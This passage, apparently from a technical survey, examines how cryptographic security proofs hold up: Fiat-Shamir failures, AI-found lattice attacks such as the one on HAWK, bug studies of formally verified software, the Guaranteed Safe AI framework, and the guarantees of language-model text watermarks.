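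By 2006 Goldreich wanted the field to abandon the random oracle model, because people kept mistaking a sanity check for a proof. Koblitz and Menezes consider the model much safer than some other idealisations, particularly those that treat the points on an elliptic curve as featureless objects. The Bluetooth proof treated them this way and overlooked each point's second coordinate.

For 27 years, defenders of the random oracle model could point out that all the known counterexamples were contrived. That changed for the Fiat-Shamir transformation, an important use of hash functions. In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true by answering random challenges. With Fiat-Shamir, the prover computes each challenge by hashing the conversation so far, so people can check the proof later without a live exchange. In the random oracle model, this preserves soundness,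 meaning that the verifier almost never accepts a false statement.

Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, showed that soundness can fail for a standard protocol that proves a program ran correctly. Researchers had studied the protocol widely, and versions of it were in practical use. For every choice of hash function, there is a program for which a cheating prover can get a false result accepted. Any program, including a useful one, can also be rewritten so that it computes exactly the same function but allows false proofs of its output.

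The main attacks require the cheater to influence how the program is written. They don't show a danger to verifiers who insist on an honestly written program, and they don't break the many digital signatures that use Fiat-Shamir. But checking that a program computes the right function is no longer enough. This matters for proposed proofs of training, which would let a developer prove how it trained a model, because the developer may also have written the software.

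### HAWK

The signature scheme HAWK depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its designers started with a highly structured lattice and disguised it with a transformation. An attacker who could recognise the two as the same lattice seen differently could recover the signing key. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, observed that HAWK's proofs had become more rigorous but still depended on a new hard problem. The US standards institute NIST had asked for more analysis of that problem.

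The lattice-based scheme HAWK had survived two years of public review. Researchers had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in its lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether finding one was feasible. According to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, Claude Mythos Preview found a usable symmetry in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The human supervising it was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly helped with project management.

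The attack still takes exponential time, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its intended security. For HAWK-256, a small test version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The loss is less certain at the sizes meant for real use. The upper limit for HAWK-512 is 108 bits, but Aumasson also mentions a speculative estimate of 81. No production system used HAWK.

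HAWK's designers withdrew it from the standardisation process. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University that larger keys would make HAWK secure but too inefficient to compete. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, he says that the team knowingly took a risk for efficiency, and that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results after the model did, in the same week. Other lattice schemes were unaffected because the symmetry is specific to HAWK's lattice.

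Some assumptions fail much more completely. SIKE, an encryption scheme based on a different area of mathematics, had passed NIST's early rounds when researchers published an attack in 2022. Breaking it took an hour on an ordinary PC, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. The attack left SIKE unusable, while HAWK could still be made secure with larger keys, which would slow it down.

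### The exponential time hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. According to the exponential time hypothesis, any algorithm for it needs at least 2^(*dn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *d* above zero. The refutations of October 2026 gave an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. The simpler proof that Cook describes, by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, is 18 pages long and self-contained.

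Theorists had used the hypothesis mainly to argue that other problems have no fast algorithms. Those arguments lose their support, although the problems may still be hard. Common encryption schemes do not assume the hypothesis. The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, and a proof that they are equal would be far more damaging to cryptography.

Still, the new algorithm already has a cryptographic use. A footnote in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. (CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, includes several cryptographers who saw Anthropic's lattice results before publication.) An assumption can therefore weaken because of progress on a seemingly unrelated problem.

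### Structured lattices

The largest change of the year concerned a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Someone hides a list of numbers and publishes many equations about them, each slightly wrong. School algebra would recover the numbers if the equations were exact, but the errors appear to make this hard even for quantum computers, which could break RSA if they were large enough.

In plain LWE, the coefficients of the equations are unrelated random numbers, so public keys are large. In the structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, a short list of numbers generates many equations through algebraic rules, which makes keys smaller and computation faster. NIST chose structured lattices for its new signature standard, ML-DSA, and its new key-agreement standard, ML-KEM, which web browsers already use. The best practical attacks ignored the extra structure (Ryan 2026, *Answering your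 questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*), and cryptographers estimated security as if structured lattices were as hard to break as unstructured ones.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure of module lattices. A module lattice has a degree *n*, the size of each structured component, and a rank *k*, the number of components. For a fixed rank, the algorithm takes about *n*^(*c* log *n*) steps for some constant *c*. This quasi-polynomial growth is far slower than exponential growth.

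We can learn little from the formula about any particular key size without knowing the constant *c*. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use *n* = 256. With logarithms to base 2, the attack would take 256^8, or 2^64, operations if *c* were 1, which would be alarming, but 2^1024 if *c* were 16. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it needs, and concluded that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. At these sizes the older attacks still need far fewer operations than the new one, and even they are far from feasible.

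Another reason the standards escape for now is that the algorithm gains its advantage as the degree grows, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing the rank and keeping the degree at 256. FN-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST is still standardising, uses degrees of 512 or 1,024. Ryan advises people who already use these schemes to change nothing yet, since a rushed replacement is more likely to expose their data than the new algorithm is. He also thinks cryptographers should reassess the schemes' key strengths.

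Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, drew a harsher conclusion shortly before the papers came out. He wrote that nobody can still consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers, and that constants in such algorithms often improve. He had long asked why the standards did not accept larger keys in return for less structure. CIRG also expects improvements soon but leaves open whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. The two judgements are compatible because a theorem that assumes no polynomial or nearly polynomial quantum algorithm exists for these problems can no longer rely on that assumption, while the security estimate for ML-KEM at its actual size has not changed.

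In the same release, Anthropic reported no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no faster attack by ordinary computers on mainstream schemes of either type. Companion results strengthened the theoretical foundations of the unstructured schemes. CIRG counts all this as meaningful evidence for their security. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how hard the models had searched, and CIRG has asked AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. CIRG also recommends schemes that combine two unrelated problems, so that an attacker must solve both.

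In August, Daniel Simon, whose 1994 algorithm influenced the discovery of quantum factoring, had posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Published reductions connect this problem to plain LWE, which uses unstructured lattices, so the claim threatened the conservative schemes most directly. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), specialists soon found gaps in two of the draft's lemmas. At that stage, the algorithm might still have worked for reasons Simon had not proved.

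On 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry showed that the algorithm discards so much information that it either gives wrong answers or needs exponential time, so repairing the written proof would not help. They released code that lets a computer check their argument. Bernstein (2026) summarised the result as a ratio of computation to success probability of at least 2^(*n*/9). Simon posted a revised paper in October, but the three have not withdrawn their refutation.

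### Weaknesses not yet published

Outsiders cannot yet assess one set of findings in this way, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found the weaknesses behind the National Security Agency's call for immediate upgrades. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

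They have not named the affected systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, says he was briefed on the matter. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Until someone publishes the details, it is hard to judge how much assurance a proof gives if it reduces a scheme's security to the RSA or elliptic-curve problem. The recommended replacements depend on the structured lattices that Anthropic's quantum algorithm had called into question five days earlier, though that attack would need far more quantum computation than breaking RSA.

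In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green noted that the world was already replacing its public-key algorithms, so there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at attacking them. At best, cryptographers would gain real confidence in the underlying mathematical problems that survive the attacks, though in the worst case none would survive.

### Learning parity with noise

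Pseudorandom codes, the basis of several watermarks with security proofs, depend on a relative of LWE called learning parity with noise, or LPN. The task in LPN is to recover a secret string of bits from a set of clues. Each clue gives a random set of positions in the string and whether the number of ones there is odd or even, but a fixed fraction of these odd-or-even answers are wrong.

In his 2012 survey *Cryptography from Learning Parity with Noise*, Krzysztof Pietrzak described LPN as equivalent to decoding random linear codes, a problem researchers had studied for half a century. He added that known quantum algorithms did not solve it. But in 2000 Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman had found an algorithm that is faster than trying every possible secret. Given enough clues, it takes roughly 2^(*n*/log *n*) steps for a secret of *n* bits. A watermark's parameters have to allow for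 this algorithm.

Ring-LWE is weaker after the 2026 results and plain LWE held up, but neither outcome settles how much to trust LPN. Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits a kind of algebraic structure that standard LPN lacks, and CIRG's assessment does not discuss LPN.

### Failures between the assumption and the scheme

A sound assumption protects a scheme only if the proof correctly connects the two. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, August 2026) reports a search for places where that connection fails. AI agents proposed, tested and refined attacks on published schemes, and a researcher then judged the evidence. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or did not meet their stated claims. Each failure occurred one level above the supporting assumption, so the scheme could break even if the underlying problem remained hard.

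One of the eight was a commitment scheme, which is supposed to let someone fix a value now and reveal it later without changing it, but a cheater could always open the same commitment to any message. An electronic voting protocol was supposed to protect voters from coercion by letting them produce convincing fake receipts, but the fakes were statistically different from real ones. In a signature scheme, two readable messages of the same length had the same digest, the short fingerprint that the scheme signs.

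Two kinds of mistake recurred. Some constructions applied an algebraic operation that erased or exposed a relation they were meant to hide. In others, the proof or the choice of parameters assumed one probability distribution while the scheme produced another. Olejnik's *AI grinding* describes a case with both faults, a system for computing on encrypted data that a journal published in August. He found the problem on the day he began looking. Some kinds of noise that the system allowed disappeared, and an attacker could then usually compute the secret key from the public key. The journal paper claimed a reduction from Ring-LWE, but the conversion did not preserve the distribution of errors, so the reduction did not hold as stated.

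Naskrecki also reports three targets on which the search found no attack, though their guarantees were narrower than a casual reader might think. These three and the eight failures can't be used to estimate a failure rate for published schemes, because the targets were not a random sample. Many were also recent or specialised and had received far less scrutiny than TLS or ML-KEM. The same is true of new watermarks and compute controls.

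Aumasson predicted in July that language models would find errors in security proofs. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a collection of 191 code-breaking tasks mostly based on schemes from four NIST competitions, provides an example. One target was KINDI, a lattice encryption scheme with a published proof of security against attackers who can request decryptions. The model Mythos 5 recovered KINDI's secret key by observing how decryption reacted to chosen inputs. The attack exposed a mistake in the proof that, as far as the benchmark's creators know, nobody had reported before.

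## Bug surveys of systems with machine-checked proofs

People checked most of the proofs in the case histories by reading them. A computer can also check a proof, and over the past two decades programmers have used such checking to prove properties of working software. Researchers have searched some of these programs for faults and recorded where each one was. These surveys give a fairer picture of what proofs achieve than a collection of famous failures does.

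### What the computer checks

A reduction limits what attackers can do, assuming that a certain problem is hard to solve. A machine-checked proof about software usually shows that a program does what a written specification requires for every possible input. It needs no hardness assumption, but it does need a mathematical model of the code and of the machine that runs it.

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers verify code in the company's cryptographic library. They turn an algorithm from a published standard into a formal specification and convert its Rust implementation into a mathematical model. They then prove that the model matches the specification, using software that checks each step of the proof.

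The specification may be too weak. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The specification may also describe something insecure. A verified implementation of OCB2, for example, would have correctly implemented a broken mode. The trusted computing base is everything that a proof assumes is correct. It includes the specification, the proof checker, the operating system and the hardware, and often the compiler.

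### Random tests of C compilers

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and a mistake in the translation can make a correct program give wrong answers without warning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, looked for such mistakes with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the answers. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong.

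"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Of these bugs, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. It had six mistranslation bugs, all in a part that the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from a gap in the model of the PowerPC processor, which put no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. The next tool in the chain rejected the faulty instructions, so neither bug silently produced a wrong program. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the unproved part. Yang and colleagues then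 tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations. CompCert was the only one of the 11 in which they found no bugs in the stages that optimise code.

This is close to a controlled comparison, because the proven and unproven compilers faced the same tests. But Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, and people who write proofs may be more careful programmers anyway. Carefulness doesn't easily explain the results, though, because the same team wrote both the part covered by the proof, where the tests found no bugs, and the part next to it, where they did.

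### Three verified distributed systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system must keep copies of data consistent across several servers when messages arrive late or servers crash. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to program.

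The team found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer that connects the proven code to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. The team also looked specifically for bugs in the protocols and found none.

Most of the bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. Verdi, for example, assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. The 2002 SSH proof did not account for this either. Another crash happened in code generated from verified source. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server helping it catch up ran out of a kind of memory that the proof did not track.

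A more troubling bug was in IronFleet's build tool, which stopped reading the verifier's report after the first message. If the prover crashed, the tool accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. IronFleet's specification also didn't require a server to carry out a repeated request only once. The program did this correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include this property and that they had known about the omission.

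For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four mature systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one of these. They warn against comparing the totals, since the systems without proofs are larger, have many more features and have far more users reporting problems. Comparing only the protocol bugs is still informative, because experienced teams do make protocol mistakes and a long search found none where there was a proof. A fault in proven code can survive only if the specification or the verifier has a matching fault that hides it.

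The survey also suggests that testers should look at the interfaces where the bugs were found. These were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of everything the proofs assumed to be correct. Automated tests aimed at them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Where cryptographic libraries go wrong

Most cryptographic software has no machine-checked proof. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) classified 312 vulnerabilities published between 2010 and 2020 in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. Errors in handling memory made up 37.2% of them, and cryptographic issues made up 27.2%. Heartbleed was a memory error. OpenSSL failed to check the length of a request, which in 2014 let attackers read the private memory of web servers.

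Machine-checked proofs can rule out memory errors, which a reduction does not address even if it is tight and its assumption is sound. The percentages describe only libraries written in C and C++, which leave memory safety to the programmer, and nearly half of the vulnerabilities were in OpenSSL. Blessing and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities, of which only 17% originated in libraries. Most of the others came from applications that misused a library, which verifying the library would not have prevented.

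HACL\*, a verified library used in Firefox and Linux, has a longer record than the research prototypes. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), by one of the library's creators, reviews nine years of use. The developers generated about 135,000 lines of low-level code from verified source and twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified support code, for instance when they ran the library on types of computer the developers had not tested.

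### The dispute over libcrux

Karthikeyan Bhargavan is also chief research scientist at Cryspen, which makes libcrux, a newer and only partly verified library that includes the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In early February 2026, Nadim Kobeissi of the auditing firm Symbolic Software published a set of vulnerabilities in libcrux and related packages. Bhargavan replied on 12 February and acknowledged two recent bugs, one of them his own, in a fallback routine and an unverified wrapper. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

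Symbolic Software answered with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which describes three errors and refers to Cryspen as "CE Labs". Two were in Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM, which had a wrong rounding constant and lacked a conversion step, although the program followed the standard in both places. The third was a lemma, an intermediate claim in a proof, which stated that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit.

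A proof checker should reject such a lemma. According to Symbolic Software, the default settings made the checker accept slow proofs without examining them, and no automated run ever changed the setting. This conflicts with Bhargavan's earlier statement that the whole code had to pass verification again before any change could go in. The lemma supports Symbolic Software's account, because it had been in the repository since March 2025 and was very unlikely to have passed a real check.

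*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) brought the count to 13 vulnerabilities across libcrux and a companion library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, and consisted of the three above and a wrong description of multiplication in ML-DSA. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, but the two projects differed greatly in how clearly they documented what their proofs covered and in whether they routinely ran those proofs.

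Cryspen accepted many of the individual reports. Cryspen (2026) credited Kobeissi with first reporting two of the issues it fixed in February, and Symbolic Software (2026) records that the company corrected two departures from the ML-DSA standard on 4 March. Cryspen's *Security Policy* describes libcrux as pre-release software and says the company will publish an advisory for every release that fixes bugs. Bhargavan's claim about the verified code came before most of the findings against it. The claim remains true in the sense that the two specification errors did not make the program wrong, but because of those errors a completed proof would have linked the program to the wrong function.

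In April the firm turned to Hax, the tool that converts libcrux's Rust code into the model that the checker examines. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) presents five small programs written to show where the model differs from the running program or leaves out a property that security depends on. In one, the modeled program halts if a number grows too large, but software compiled for release silently continues with a wrong value. The checker fully approved three of the five. Symbolic Software's experiments also confirmed that Hax gives real assurance for simpler code, such as loops that run a fixed number of times.

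### Proofs written by AI

Until 2026, verifying software took experts years, so it was rarely done. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

In November a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the reference software for Signal's encryption protocol (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). Lean, a proof checker, verified them. The theorems cover authentication, the secrecy of the opening handshake, and two limits on the damage from a stolen key: earlier messages stay secret, and the conversation can become secure again.

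These are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation, so they narrow the gap between theorem and program that caused trouble in SSH and TLS. Because they concern machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler or a translator such as Hax. They still depend on about 26,000 lines that specify the properties and model the processor. Those lines amount to less than half a percent of the length of the proof, but the checker can't verify that they describe the right properties or the real chip.

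### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this method from programs to the behaviour of AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a given kind of harm.

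The framework does not specify what the verifier examines. Large neural networks are difficult to verify directly with existing tools, so an alternative is to check each plan or program the AI proposes before anyone acts on it.

Critics object that this puts the danger in the two parts that are assumed to be correct. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that many of the threats people worry about involve biology or society, which nobody can model precisely enough. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a reliable model of what it does in a human body. The surveys partly support the objection. CompCert's developers missed a size limit in their model of a documented processor, and IronFleet's specification left out a property that many users would expect.

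Supporters of the framework accept that these parts are difficult, but reply that a world model does not have to be complete or certain. It can allow for a range of possibilities, and the guarantee holds as long as the truth lies within that range. They also propose starting in areas where engineers already have good models, and having the system fall back on a safe mode if events contradict the model. People can read and criticise an explicit model more easily than assumptions buried in a neural network.

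The reply is convincing for a power grid or a factory, but weaker for an AI system that acts freely among people. Given a wide enough range of possibilities, almost any action would do harm in some of them, so the verifier could approve very little. Errors in the model would also be harder to find. Random tests exposed the gap in CompCert's processor model because a wrong answer took little effort to produce and was easy to recognise, but there is no such test for a mistaken model of an epidemic.

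The British research agency ARIA took up the approach in 2024 with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led. Of the approach's three parts, the verifier has advanced fastest since then, with help from the same AI systems that people want to make safe. The Signal project has all three parts on a small scale: a model of the processor, a list of security properties and an independent checker. But the processor has a published instruction set, and cryptographers had spent years working out which properties a messaging protocol should have. For an AI system acting in the wider world, people would have to write the model and the list of properties from scratch, and a faster prover would not help them check whether either was right.

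## What the theorems about watermarks promise and rule out

A watermark is much easier to specify than safe AI behaviour, because a key holder only has to be able to recognise it. Even so, the theorems about watermarks concern at least five properties, and a scheme can have one without another. Other theorems show that some combinations are impossible.

### How a key gets into the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, point out that the probabilities are explicit numbers and only the draw is random. A designer can hide a watermark in either the probabilities or the draw. One method raises the probabilities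 of tokens that a secret key picks out. The other leaves the probabilities unchanged and uses the key to compute the "random" numbers for the draw. Either way, the text agrees with the key more often than it would by chance, and a detector that has the key can measure the agreement.

The room for a watermark depends on the text's entropy, which measures the uncertainty of each token choice in bits. A fair choice between two tokens has one bit. When a model recites the alphabet, the next token is almost certain, so a key has almost nothing to influence. Many theorems use empirical entropy, which counts log₂(1/*p*) bits for each token, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. A token with a one-in-eight chance contributes three bits.

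### Five separate promises

- False-positive bound. If someone writes a text without any knowledge of the key, the detector flags it with at most a stated probability. Papers on watermarks usually call this soundness.
- Distortion-freeness. Averaged over keys, a single marked response has exactly the same distribution as an unmarked one.
- Undetectability. Without the key, no efficient program can tell the marked model from the unmarked one, even after many queries.
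- Robustness. The detector still flags a marked text after a stated set of edits.
- Unforgeability. Nobody can produce a text that the detector flags but that is far from everything the model wrote for them, even after seeing many marked texts.

Robustness, undetectability and a bound on false positives are separate guarantees, and a scheme can have one without another. If a model ignored every question and printed a long secret string, its output would be easy to recognise even after heavy editing, but the model would be useless. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, require undetectability partly to exclude such schemes. A detector that never flags anything never produces a false positive, but it has no robustness.

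A watermark can be distortion-free without being undetectable. Suppose the software uses the same stored list of random numbers for every response. Each response on its own has the right distribution, because the list was random. But Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, explain that the first token of every response is then biased in the same way, as is the second, so anyone who asks several questions can notice. Storing many lists and choosing among them delays this discovery but slows detection, since the detector has to try each list. Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues had proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023. Song and Shahabi think that guarantees for a single response give a false sense of security, because people normally have long conversations with a model.

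The false-positive bound has a similar gap, because it covers only texts whose writers had no contact with the key, even indirectly through marked text. Song and Shahabi consider this too narrow when most people read and reuse what models write. The bound is also an average over possible keys. If a provider keeps one key for years, its detector will flag a given essay every time or never, so a wrongly flagged author cannot clear her name by having the text retested.

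### Schemes with numerical guarantees

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes software that uses a key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new token. The software then adds a constant to the score of every green token. A constant of 2 multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by about 7.4, which raises a 50% chance to 88%. But if a red token has a probability of 99.9%, the constant lowers it only to 99.3%, so that step adds almost no evidence of the watermark.

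The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. If *g* is the green share of the vocabulary and *G* of *T* tokens are green, the test statistic is

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*)).

With a green share of one half, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens has *z* = 30/7.07 = 4.24. By the normal approximation, chance alone would produce a count this high about once in 90,000 texts, and an exact calculation gives about once in 75,000. A university that checked a million honest essays of this length at this threshold should expect to accuse about a dozen of their authors.

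This calculation assumes that the 200 tests are independent. They are not if the text repeats itself, because the same pair of neighbouring tokens always gives the same result. Suppose the text contains only 100 different pairs, each of which occurs twice, and 65 of them are green. The detector counts 130 green tokens out of 200, but only 100 of those tests are independent. The correct statistic is (65 − 50)/5 = 3, and a score that high occurs by chance in about one in 740 texts. Song lyrics, tables and legal boilerplate could cause this error. A detector can avoid it by counting each distinct pair once.

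The green list changes the model's token probabilities, so it is not distortion-free. Its numerical guarantee covers false positives. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also bounded the expected number of green tokens in marked text, using spike entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Editing one token affects at most two tests, its own and the next token's, so the green count falls gradually as people edit.

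In 2022, Aaronson proposed a rule that leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. A keyed function of the last few tokens assigns each candidate token *j* a number *u*_j between 0 and 1. The software then picks the candidate with the smallest value of −ln(*u*_j)/*p*_j, where *p*_j is the probability the model gives token *j*. When the *u*_j are truly random, this value follows an exponential distribution with rate *p*_j. Each candidate's chance of having the smallest value is proportional to its rate, so token *j* is chosen with probability exactly *p*_j.

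The winning token tends to have a high *u*. The detector adds up −ln(1 − *u*) for the tokens in the text. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) describes this sum with the sign reversed. In unmarked text, each term averages 1. If the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, the winner has the larger of two random numbers and its term averages 1.5. Over 200 tokens, the total would be about 300 instead of 200, which is about seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. If only one token is possible, the term averages 1 and there is no signal.

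The exact match holds for one draw with fresh numbers. The numbers repeat whenever the same few tokens recur, so someone who repeats a prompt can get the same answer repeatedly. Wang and Shang therefore count the rule among those that favour certain short phrases. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had a working prototype of a text watermark, and *TextSeal2* (2026) cites a technical report that OpenAI released in October 2026 on a watermark called textGrain.

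Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. It draws many candidates from the model's own distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. A keyed function of the recent text gives each candidate a score for the round, usually 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score in each pair advances to the next round, where it gets a new score, and a coin toss settles ties. The last candidate left becomes the next token. To check a text for the watermark, the detector averages the scores of its tokens.

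A single match between two candidates shows why this can leave the distribution intact. Suppose a token has probability *p*. Both candidates are that token with probability *p*², in which case it wins. Exactly one candidate is that token with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), in which case it wins half the time, averaged over random scores, because the contest treats both candidates alike. The token's total chance of winning is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*. When the candidates differ, the winner has a score of 1 with probability 3/4, so marked text has a higher average score than unmarked text, which averages 1/2.

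The version with two-way matches is distortion-free for a single token, and for a whole response if the software turns the watermark off whenever a context repeats. Neither property is undetectability in the cryptographic sense. The published evidence that the watermark survives editing comes from experiments. As with the green list, a user can calculate or measure the false-positive rate for a text of a given length.

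### Undetectable watermarks

Cryptographers wanted a stronger guarantee that watermarks preserve quality. Christ and Gunn argue that nobody can measure a watermark's effect on every use of a model. Undetectability makes such measurements unnecessary, because any efficiently computable measure of quality that gave different results for marked and unmarked text could be used to detect the mark.

These theorems are asymptotic. They show that an attacker's chance of success falls faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, grows. They do not specify how long the key or the text must be to keep that chance to, for example, one in a million. Bellare made the same complaint about early security proofs in general.

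Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir built the first undetectable scheme in 2023. The software generates ordinary text until the passage has enough entropy that it is very unlikely ever to occur again. It then applies a keyed function to that passage to produce the random numbers used to choose the words that follow. To anyone without the key, these numbers look freshly random each time. The detector tries every stretch of text as a possible starting passage and checks whether the text after it fits the numbers that passage would produce.

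This scheme assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography. Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, add that it works even if the average token has very little entropy. But changing one word in the starting passage changes all the numbers that depend on it. The theorem therefore applies only if a long stretch of text stays unchanged, and it gives no guarantee if an editor changes even a small fixed proportion of tokens at random.

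Pseudorandom codes remove this weakness. They generate an endless supply of different bit strings, called codewords, that look random without the key. A key holder can recognise each one even after many of its bits have changed. Christ and Gunn use a fresh codeword for each response in place of random bits. Suppose the vocabulary is just 0 and 1, and the model gives 1 a probability of 10%. If the next codeword bit is 1, the software outputs 1 with probability 20%, and if the codeword bit is 0, it outputs 0. Both codeword bits are equally likely, so the output is still 1 exactly 10% of the time on average, but it matches the codeword bit more than half the time. When the model gives 1 a probability of 50%, the output always matches the codeword bit. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, and the detector runs the decoder on it.

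The proof of undetectability is much like the one for the XOR cipher. If truly random bits replaced the codewords, the output would have exactly the model's distribution, so a program that could detect the watermark could also tell codewords from random strings.

In Christ and Gunn's code, the key is a list of parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions that, before noise, contain an even number of ones. A random string passes about half of the checks, and a damaged codeword passes more. If 20% of the bits are wrong, a check on 3 positions still comes out even 61% of the time. For a check on 30 positions, the probability exceeds one half by only about one in ten million. The checks have to be small to survive errors, but an attacker can find small checks by trying every set of positions. Christ and Gunn let the size of the checks grow with log *n* for codewords of *n* bits. An exhaustive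 search then takes about *n*^(log *n*) steps, which is quasi-polynomial growth like that of the quantum algorithm for structured lattices. Some practical versions use checks on three positions, so the search takes little computation.

Christ and Gunn assume either that learning parity with noise resists attackers who take about 2^√*n* steps, or that it and a second problem, planted XOR, both resist all polynomial-time attackers. Under either assumption, they prove that for any fixed error rate below one half there is a code that tolerates every pattern of substitutions up to that rate. They also build codes that tolerate random deletions of any fixed proportion below 100%. The watermarks have weaker guarantees, which cover random substitutions. The guarantees also cover random deletions if the mismatches between text and codeword are assumed to behave like independent coin tosses, which Wang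 and Shang call clearly unrealistic.

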